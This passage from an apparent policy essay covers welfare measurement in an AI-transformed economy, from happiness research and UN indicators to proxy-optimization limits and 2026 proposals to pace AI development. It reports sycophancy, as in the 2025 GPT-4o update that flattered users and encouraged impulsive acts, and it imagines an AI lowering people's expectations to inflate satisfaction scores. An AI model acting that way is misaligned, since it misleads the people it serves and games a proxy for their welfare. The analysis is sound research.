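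The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rose faster above that income than below it. Prosperous people had given 89 percent of the possible positive answers to the earlier yes-or-no questions, which left little room to record further gains.

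Even the smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the team had assumed the $100,000 threshold instead of estimating it. When he estimated the curve from the data, a straight line fitted about as well. The data also included few observations above $200,000.

Income also explains little of how people feel from moment to moment. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Life satisfaction differs more by income. In a later comparison described in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, Killingsworth found that it averaged just above 4 out of 7 among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the very rich. He took the figures for the rich from separate studies, and the comparison can't show that money caused the whole difference.

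### When the ladder itself moves

"The best possible life for you" may mean more in a rich economy than in a poor one. Prati and Senik (2024), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call such a change rescaling and express it with a simple formula:

reported score = (h − k) / d

Here h is how satisfied the person really is, k is the level that person would score as 0, and d is the size of one step on the scale. Suppose h is 60, k is 0 and d is 10, so the score is 6. If h rises to 72 while the person's idea of the best possible life rises from 100 to 120, d grows to 12 and the score is still 6.

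In 1964, Americans rated their lives at 6.80 on average and said they had been at 5.91 five years earlier, but the 1959 survey had recorded an average of 6.59. Either people misremembered or they had changed how they used the scale. To estimate the memory error, Prati and Senik questioned 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart. The average error was 0.11 points, far less than the gap of 0.68.

They then corrected the whole American series. True satisfaction rose about 2.5-fold between 1959 and 2008 if people's scales had only stretched, and roughly doubled if the scales had only shifted upwards. Prati and Senik describe this growth as comparable to that of GDP. When they asked Americans directly, 41 percent said their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, while 20 percent said it had fallen.

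People's standards for calling themselves satisfied can also fall, which hides harm. Ukrainians' reported satisfaction rose by half a point during the pandemic, then returned to its pre-pandemic level after the Russian invasion. After correction for this rescaling, satisfaction was well below that level.

The correction assumes that people's average memory error is the same over five years as over two weeks. If people believe that life gets better, they may remember the distant past as worse than it was, and the corrected series would then rise too fast. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, avoided relying on memory by tracking how much events such as bereavement and unemployment changed Germans' satisfaction scores. Between 1991 and 2022 the average effect shrank by about 35 percent. If these events hurt as much as they used to, each step on the scale now covers about one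 and a half times as much satisfaction as before. Harrison allowed for people's age and for how common each event had become, but some events may hurt less than they used to for other reasons.

Rescaling therefore makes a flat score hard to interpret. Prati and Senik think people probably both rescale and get used to better conditions, and we can't tell the two apart from the score alone. If AI made a country ten times richer within a decade, people's idea of the best possible life could change faster than in any past survey.

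### How approval can teach flattery

Ratings of AI answers have a shorter history and are under much stronger optimization pressure. When developers tune a language model to win people's approval, it learns to do whatever earns it, which can include agreeing with the user.

Suppose users describe quarrels in which they were at fault, and 55 percent of them prefer an answer that takes their side to one that doesn't. If nothing else in the reward favours honesty, this slight preference for flattery is enough for strong training to make the model take the user's side almost every time, even though 45 percent of users preferred the other answer.

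OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

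Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI released the update because standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed to the problem.

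### Flattering advice in experiments

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic answers affect people. They first put requests for advice to 11 AI models, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 online forum posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

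They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an answer that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

| After flattering answers, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
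| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a letter to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Yet across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more willing to return to the same adviser. Telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

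Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The evidence is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where outside judges had already found the person in the wrong.

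The models in these tests are from the GPT-4o generation, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the leading models of late 2026 flatter people. After the failed update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good. Sycophancy tests can reduce flattery, but they don't remove the reason for it. Participants preferred the answers that misled them, and any developer who trains on users' approval has to work against that preference.

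### A survey score and a product rating

Hardly anyone optimizes a national satisfaction score directly. Gallup surveys roughly a thousand people a year in most countries, and ministers don't lose their jobs over the results. The score's main weakness is that growth may push incomes, and the standards by which people judge their lives, beyond the range in which researchers have checked it. Under the stricter definition of Goodhart's law, that would be an extrapolation error.

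Product ratings are under constant pressure, like the engagement data that companies also use to compare versions. The failed update was partly a case of extremal Goodhart, because a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, and clicks became harmful once training gave them more weight. But Cheng's participants also preferred flattery when they read a single answer from a model that hadn't been trained on their clicks. The rating already left out something important within its ordinary range, and training made that omission matter more.

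### If someone targeted life satisfaction

Life satisfaction is one of the indicators in the United Nations' work on measures beyond GDP, so governments may come under more pressure to raise it. They could do this honestly by improving health or reducing unemployment. Prati and Senik's formula implies that there is also an easier way, which is to lower people's idea of the best possible life. Someone whose satisfaction is 60 scores 6 if the best life they can imagine is worth 100. If they come to believe that the best possible life is worth only 86, the same life scores about 7.

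A government could raise its satisfaction score by hiding how people live elsewhere, which would lower expectations, or by changing when it runs the survey and whom it includes. An AI system that talked with people every day could raise the score further, because it could learn what makes each person content with less. These methods are more tempting because satisfaction is only weakly related to income. At a slope of 0.4, persuading everyone to answer one step higher would raise the national score as much as a twelvefold rise in income.

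Lowering people's expectations isn't always deceptive. Someone who stops envying a neighbour may really be happier, and therapists help people in similar ways. But resignation can produce the same satisfaction score, so rewarding a system only for the score would not favour real happiness over resignation.

### The case for asking people

Self-reports are loosely defined, but they can predict later behaviour and health. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022 that people in three countries who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and that people who rated their health lower were more likely to end up in hospital. The relationship was nearly linear, and a single rating predicted these outcomes better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

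Answers also respond to events in the expected direction. In German data from the 1980s that Prati and Senik analysed, becoming unemployed lowered life satisfaction by 0.8 points and marriage raised it by about a quarter of a point. Different ways of asking also tend to give similar results. Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* notes that people who reconstruct the previous day from a diary give answers comparable to those collected by prompting people during the day.

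Happiness and health are linked partly because illness makes people less happy. Bette Liu and colleagues followed about 720,000 British women and reported in 2016 that unhappy women were no more likely to die than happy ones, after adjusting for their health at the start of the study. This is evidence against the idea that happiness prolongs life, but not against using self-reported happiness as a sign of how someone is doing.

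Unlike GDP or engagement, self-reports come from the person concerned, and better questions can correct some of their faults. In 2023 Gallup agreed to ask people around the world where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier, so researchers can look for rescaling. An AI company could ask users a month later whether its advice had helped. People who had lost a friend by following flattering advice might rate it differently, though some would still blame the friend.

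## Many indicators or one index

GDP, engagement and life satisfaction can each fail as a measure of welfare in a different way, so a government that watches several is less likely to miss a serious decline than one that watches only one. A government can publish them separately on a dashboard or combine them into a headline index.

A dashboard of separate indicators lets people see which part of life is getting worse. But if health improves while social ties weaken, it doesn't show whether people are better off overall. An index does give an overall result, because its designers have already decided how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another. It also gives a government, or an AI system working for it, one number to maximize.

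### How an average can hide a collapse

Suppose a country scores four parts of life from 0 to 100. Over some years income and health improve, housing stays the same and social ties collapse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 100 |
| Health | 60 | 90 |
| Housing | 60 | 60 |
| Social ties | 60 | 10 |
| Ordinary average | 60 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 48 |
| Every score at least 40? | Yes | No |

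The ordinary average rises because gains of 70 points outweigh a loss of 50. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, falls by a fifth. An ordinary average always counts one point of social ties the same as one point of income. In a geometric mean, equal percentage changes offset each other, so when income is 100 and social ties are 10, a point of social ties is worth ten points of income. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean, which made it harder for a high score in one area to make up for a low score in another.

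Enough growth can still outweigh almost any loss. If the income score had no upper limit, a score of 240 would bring the geometric mean back to 60 with social ties still at 10. If the score rises in proportion to income, income would have to quadruple, which would take a little over five years at 30 percent annual growth. The Human Development Index avoids this by leaving out national income above $75,000 per person, but that also leaves out any real benefit from the extra income.

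If a score has a minimum threshold, no amount of income can make up for falling below it. But a threshold of 40 gives no warning when the score falls from 90 to 41, and someone has to justify choosing 40.

The choice of index can also change how real economies compare. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) reports that GDP per person grew by 25 percent in the United States and 17 percent in the European Union between 2010 and 2023. The EU gained 9.5 points on a well-being index from the European Commission's research centre, while the United States gained 1.2. One of the two writers helped produce the index, and both want governments to rely less on GDP. Still, the contrast is plausible, since American life expectancy was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2010.

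### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2024 governments asked the United Nations for a short list of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, and in May 2026 they published their proposal. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) recommends a dashboard with four components:

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
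|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths from conflict; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income; healthy life expectancy; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent; women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people; environmental assets |

Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data.

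One of the 31 is a multidimensional poverty index, which counts how many kinds of deprivation each person suffers at once. Separate averages can't show this. If 20 percent of people lack clean water and 20 percent lack schooling, the two groups could be the same people or together make up 40 percent of the population. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, recommend including such counting measures for what they add to dashboards and ordinary indices.

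The experts also wanted a headline index but could not agree on one. They described two possibilities:

- Household disposable income per person, adjusted up or down according to whether a country is more or less equal than a fixed reference level.
- The same figure with further reductions where a country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or other areas.

Governments could calculate the first from widely available data. The second needs weights for things that have no price. The group notes that researchers have estimated how much income people would trade for a longer life, but not for several other parts of well-being. Equal weights are easy to explain but arbitrary. Weights from life satisfaction surveys reflect people's own experience, but come from past conditions and may be wrong in an economy that AI has transformed. The group suggests the median as one possible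 benchmark, but if that median moved from year to year, a decline that hit every country equally would bring no penalty.

Marc Fleurbaey argues in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that the index should determine what goes on the dashboard. He advised the expert group, which agreed on the dashboard and left the index for later. Economists connected with the UN have proposed a rival headline figure, "gross national sustainable development" (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, *Progressing Beyond GDP*, 2026).

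Governments haven't agreed on a headline number either. According to the United Nations (2026), more than 160 governments and organizations sent comments over the summer. According to a paper sent to governments in September, some wanted no headline number, some a few and some a single index. In November the two countries leading the talks, Spain and Malaysia, set out a plan for negotiating a General Assembly resolution.

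Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed 13 published responses to the experts' report, including one of their own. Most welcomed the report, but several warned that officials would keep using GDP because it is one simple number. Some thought 31 indicators were too many for setting priorities, while others feared that a single index would defeat the purpose of looking beyond GDP. Critics also found the treatment of biodiversity weak and doubted that poorer countries could collect all the data without lasting financial help.

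### Adjusting income for inequality

An inequality-adjusted income figure could be useful for AI policy, because AI may raise average income while most people gain little. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes one as an early warning for regulators. It uses the Gini coefficient G, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it:

GAGI = (1 − G) × GDP per person / consumer prices

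Kandasamy sets the result to 1 in 2010 and finds that it has since lagged behind GDP per person in every G7 country, with a wider gap after 2022. He does not claim that AI caused this.

Inequality explains little of the American gap. The American Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by only 3 percent. Most of the gap arises because Kandasamy takes GDP figures already adjusted for inflation and divides them by consumer prices, which rose by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2023. GDP per person grew by 25 percent, but the index falls to about 0.87 when it would rise to 1.21 without the second adjustment. Kandasamy replies, correctly, that consumer prices can rise faster than the prices of what a country produces, but correcting for this means dividing by the ratio of the two price indices. He has not yet tested a version that adjusts for inflation only once.

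A correctly calculated Gini adjustment can also miss a large loss. Suppose the richest tenth of people receive half of all income and everyone else shares the rest equally. AI then triples average income and raises the top tenth's share to 85 percent. The other nine-tenths end up 10 percent poorer.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average income | +200% |
| Average income × (1 − G) | +25% |
| Atkinson-adjusted income, inequality aversion of 1 | +7% |
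| Atkinson-adjusted income, inequality aversion of 2 | −9% |
| Median income | −10% |

The Atkinson adjustment finds the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. A higher setting for inequality aversion gives more weight to people with low incomes. At an aversion of 1 the adjusted figure is the geometric mean of everyone's income, and at 2 it is the harmonic mean. The UN's experts left open which inequality measure to use, and in this economy that choice would determine whether the headline figure rose or fell.

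Kandasamy intends his index as one part of a broader measure. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) multiplies economic stability, well-being and agency together, so a zero for any of them would make the total zero. As with a geometric mean, a large enough gain in one would still offset any loss in another that doesn't reduce it to zero.

### What happens to work that nobody rewards

A measure can distort behaviour just by leaving out part of a job. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others.

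Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into preparing children for tests and t₂ into encouraging their curiosity. The teacher gets 3 units of satisfaction from each unit of either kind of effort. The school can measure only test preparation, and pays a bonus of w for each unit of it. The cost of effort to the teacher is:

½(t₁² + t₂² + t₁t₂)

The last term means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The teacher does best by choosing t₁ = 2 + 4w/3 and t₂ = 2 − 2w/3, as long as neither is negative:

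| Bonus | Test preparation | Encouraging curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus. This depends on the worker caring somewhat about the job. A system that optimized only for the bonus would put no effort into encouraging curiosity, however small the bonus was.

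If the tasks instead support each other, the cost formula has a minus sign before t₁t₂, and a bonus for test preparation would raise both kinds of effort. Real targets also don't always do the damage that the first version of the example predicts. In the early 2000s, English hospital managers could lose their jobs for missing targets on waiting times, while Scotland had no such regime. Carol Propper and colleagues reported in 2010 that waits became shorter in England, with no sign that hospitals neglected care that was monitored less closely or that patients left in worse health.

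### A dashboard under strong optimization

A government that sacrifices clean air or sleep for output is more likely to face questions about the air, which is covered by the UN's 31 indicators, than about sleep, which isn't. Adding indicators protects what they cover, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result still applies to whatever the list omits.

Some of the UN list's omissions matter particularly for AI. The list has no direct measure of how much influence people have over their government or economy, which Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose. The nearest indicators ask whether people are satisfied with public services and have confidence in the civil service, and both could improve in a country run efficiently by machines. The experts acknowledge that their only digital indicator, computer skills, doesn't capture the risks of digital technology, and that the list covers mental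 health only partly.

Indicators can also lose their meaning while remaining accurate. Women's hourly pay as a share of men's would reach 100 percent if AI drove everyone's wages down to the same low level. The share of young people who are not in work, education or training is a reasonable warning sign today, but would mean something different in a country where machines did most jobs and everyone received a generous income. Computer skills may matter less once people can tell a machine what they want. The experts expect AI to affect every part of their framework and recommend regular revisions.

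Several of the dashboard's 31 indicators appear two to four years after the period they describe, so they can't give a timely warning. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would become 1.7 to 2.9 times larger in that time.

False alarms are another problem. The chance of at least one among 31 indicators is about 80 percent, by the same calculation used for the Transformation Tracker's twelve. People who want to dismiss a real decline can point to these false alarms, and a minister can nearly always find an indicator that has improved.

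### Indicators that nobody targets

One defence is to set no targets for some indicators and use them only as checks. Machine learning researchers similarly test a model on data they kept out of its training. If a targeted score rises while a related score that nobody is trying to raise stays flat, the improvement may not be real.

Schools provide some of the best evidence. In 1996 Chicago began to hold pupils back, and to put schools on probation, for poor scores on reading and maths tests. Brian Jacob found in a 2005 study that scores on these tests then rose sharply. But younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam that carried no serious consequences. Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies. Anyone who looked only at the targeted tests would have overestimated how much the younger pupils had learned.

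An indicator works as a check only while nobody targets it. If ministers lose their jobs over a bad reading, officials will try to improve the reading. Keeping the indicator secret would delay this, but it would also prevent voters from using it. A government could instead publish a broad list and each year choose a few indicators at random for closer study, such as interviews with the people the numbers describe. Officials would then find it harder to predict which figures they need to make look good.

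Such checks expose gaming better than they expose extremal failure. The state exam was useful in Chicago because it still measured what children had learned. If AI changed what people mean by the best possible life, a life satisfaction survey could mislead even if nobody had tried to raise its score. Checks against extremal failure need to include evidence that depends as little as possible on the old conditions, such as deaths or detailed accounts of how people spend their days.

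### Have dashboards changed decisions?

New Zealand is the best-known case. Its Treasury launched a dashboard of living standards in 2018, and the government presented its first Wellbeing Budget in 2019, with NZ$1.9 billion for mental health over several years. But a 2018 public inquiry had called for major changes to mental health care, so the government might have spent the money without the dashboard. The government elected in 2023 stopped calling its budgets wellbeing budgets.

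Wales went further by making well-being a legal duty. A 2015 act set seven goals, required public bodies to work towards them and created a commissioner to speak for future generations. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. The commissioner had used the act to argue against the road. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave the cost as one reason and said he would have rejected the road on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. It is unclear whether the act influenced how much weight he gave the environment.

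The United Kingdom has the most explicit link between well-being data and spending. Its statistics office began a national well-being programme in 2010, and the country now tracks 59 indicators. Treasury guidance from 2021 values a one-point rise in one of them, life satisfaction, at £13,000 per person per year. The benefits of a £1.3 million scheme would match its cost if it raised satisfaction by one point for 100 people for a year, or by a tenth of a point for 1,000 people. This lets officials compare a youth club with a bypass, but it also means a department can gain money by raising survey scores.

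The UN's experts accept that earlier efforts to move beyond GDP had little political effect. They argue that well-being measures last when governments build them into budgets, citing examples that include New Zealand, Italy and Ireland. These cases don't show that the measures changed decisions, because a government that cares about mental health or the environment is more likely both to adopt a dashboard of indicators and to spend money on those things.

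A government with a dashboard can still rely on GDP. Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, launched a national framework of 50 well-being indicators in 2023. The Point's *UN takes a step towards ending GDP era* reports that in his May 2026 budget speech, about a week after the UN experts published their list, Chalmers promoted competition reforms by saying they could add $13 billion to GDP.

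## Slowing change so that measures can be checked

The faster an economy changes, the further it moves before welfare statistics show the effect. Slower change gives the data time to arrive, but it also delays benefits and may let rivals get ahead.

### How far output moves in three years

Suppose welfare data arrive three years late, as some of the UN's indicators do. In that time, output rises by 6 percent if annual growth is 2 percent, and by about 120 percent if annual growth is 30 percent.

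The earlier formula W = x − 0.05x² gives an idea of the cost. Welfare peaks at 5 when output, x, reaches 10. Suppose a government has accurate but late data and stops growth the moment it learns that welfare has peaked:

| Annual growth | Output when the government finds out | Welfare by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 22.0 | −2.2 |

Slower growth also gives statisticians more data for the same amount of change. If they measure welfare once a year, they get about 35 readings while output doubles at 2 percent growth, but two or three at 30 percent. In the earlier example, it took 16 years to detect that a benefit had halved, and in that time an economy growing by 30 percent a year would become 67 times as large. Governments then need time to respond. Victorian towns took decades to build sewers after they knew about the problem.

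### Early stopping

AI researchers have worked out exact rules for when to stop optimizing a proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained agents on proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal and a cliff. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, optimizing the proxy harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

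In their geometric explanation, each way of behaving is a point in space. The proxy rises fastest in one direction and the true reward in another, and the angle between them, θ, measures how badly the proxy is wrong. An agent first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. When it reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn and move along that limit. Each further limit turns it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly for each unit of movement, and the true reward may start to fall.

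Karwowski and colleagues proved that an agent avoids this fall if it stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its initial value. Suppose θ, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, is at most 30 degrees, so sin θ is at most 0.5. An agent gains 1 unit of proxy per unit of movement at first, 0.7 after reaching one limit and 0.4 after reaching another. It should stop when the gain drops to 0.4, because continuing would mean moving at 66 degrees to the proxy's direction. That could be 96 degrees from the true reward's direction, which would lower the true reward. If θ could be as large as 45 degrees, the agent should stop when the gain drops to 0.7.

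The rule prevented a fall in every experiment but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the assumed angle could fall, even if most would still rise. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the rule may be no better at preventing a fall than optimizing without limit.

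A government would struggle to find that angle for GDP, because it depends partly on states that nobody has visited.

### Staying close to a known policy

Another approach lets optimization continue but penalizes departures from a policy with known results. Developers of language models often penalize KL divergence from the original model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like early stopping, since it did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail when a proxy's errors have a heavy tail. A model can reach an enormous proxy score with very little divergence and no real improvement.

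Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan derived a stronger guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). It requires the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the known policy. Let P and T be the rises in the proxy and the true reward, both in standard deviations under that policy. Let D be the distance from the known policy, measured by the square root of a quantity called chi-squared divergence. Then:

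T ≥ (P − D√(1 − r²)) / r

With a correlation of 0.9 and a distance of 1, a proxy rise of 0.8 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.4. If the proxy rises by only 0.4, the true reward could fall slightly.

Unlike the angle, this correlation can come from data in the validated range. But D becomes infinite if the new policy does anything that the known policy never does, so the guarantee does not cover such a policy. An economy that relied on the guarantee would give up any benefit that required unfamiliar conditions.

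### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different form of restraint in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take, by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, for example the top 1 percent, instead of taking the highest-ranked action.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour, so expected harm rises by at most that factor. Suppose that proxy scores follow a normal distribution and one ordinary action in a million causes a catastrophe:

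| Fraction q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behaviour) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |

The designer needs to know only that ordinary actions are rarely dangerous, and does not have to identify the dangerous ones. The quantilizer gives up the very best actions to avoid the worst surprises. Its protection also weakens with repeated use. If a 1 percent quantilizer made 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach almost 10 percent. Actions that were safe in the old economy may also be unsafe in one that AI has transformed.

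### Polanyi and Popper

The economic historian Karl Polanyi wrote in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of change often matters as much as its direction, and that governments may be able to control the rate even when they can't control the direction. His main example was enclosure, in which English landowners fenced off common land, often for sheep. He argued that the Tudor and early Stuart kings failed to stop enclosure but slowed it enough for displaced people to find other work. This is hard to check because we can't observe what would have happened if enclosure had gone faster, and historians have questioned how well the Crown enforced its laws.

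The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different reason for gradual change in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. Popper therefore recommended piecemeal reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what it expected and corrects its mistakes.

Popper's benefit depends entirely on measurement, while Polanyi's does not require any. A government that reforms slowly but never compares results learns no more than one that reforms quickly. But a weaver with ten years to change trades is better off than one with two, even if nobody records how either fares.

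### Economic models of gradual adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman formalized the case for learning about a new technology's dangers before adopting it widely in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. Its potential damage grows with its productivity, and some industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time.

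The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up if no disaster occurs. When the potential damage is large enough, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose if it goes wrong. Firms that don't bear the full damage adopt the technology too quickly. A uniform rule for all industries helps but usually can't fully correct this, because the danger differs between industries.

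A simpler example shows why it matters whether people can switch back. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of providing benefits worth 1 a year and a 10 percent chance of doing harm, and that waiting three years would reveal which. Waiting gives up expected benefits of 2.7.

- If the harm is permanent, waiting is worthwhile when the total loss would exceed 27 years of benefits.
- If people can abandon the technology once they learn the truth, adopting it at once risks only three years of harm. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a year of harm is more than nine times as bad as a year of benefits is good.

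The example assumes that people learn the truth whether or not they use the technology. If they can learn only by using it, a small trial is better than waiting, because they learn nothing by waiting.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make a case closer to Polanyi's in *Inefficient Automation*. They assume that displaced workers take a long time to move to new jobs and can borrow little in the meantime. Automation then raises output later but lowers these workers' incomes when they most need money, and firms ignore that loss when they decide how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should tax automation while workers are changing jobs, even if it doesn't care about inequality. The best pace is considerably slower than the one firms choose, and slowing automation still helps when social insurance is generous.

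This argument for a temporary tax depends on displaced workers eventually finding other work. If AI could do every job for less, the tax would delay the loss of wages, but workers would have no other jobs to move into.

### Proposals to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked to prepare for a slowdown,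 not to begin one.

One signatory was Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress. He worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Current models can teach them more, and he believed that an extra year or two of studying these models could greatly reduce the risk.

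In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside AI companies and limits on speed. The main speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

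These waits would probably delay AI by months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how AI could accelerate its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used it to estimate the delay to the automation of AI research and of nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

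| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their similarity is not independent evidence for them. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, which he calls generous.

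Amodei designed the proposal to keep AI under control, not to protect economic measures, and it would do little for them directly. A four-month delay is much shorter than a three-year lag in welfare data. It would also mostly postpone rapid growth rather than slow it. The extra months would help only if governments used them, for instance to start collecting data that arrive sooner.

### Who pays and who decides

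David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large company can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but a firm that makes many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, he had told the companies to slow down on their own and said that product liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

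The objection about costs is strong against rules that cover every model but weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to models well ahead of existing ones. Few companies can afford to train those. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's answer on liability, which is that the law should keep it and add regulation. Liability works best when a court can identify a victim and a cause, and that would be hard if the harm were that GDP had stopped tracking welfare.

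A slowdown could still favour the companies already in front, because a rule that holds every company back by the same amount preserves the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed to slow the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The potential benefit to Anthropic gives Amodei a motive for the proposal, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

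Lifland thinks the plan is too weak. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown with China, because he expects it will take many years to make superintelligence safe. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Eleven weeks after his September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws.

### Lost benefits and faster rivals

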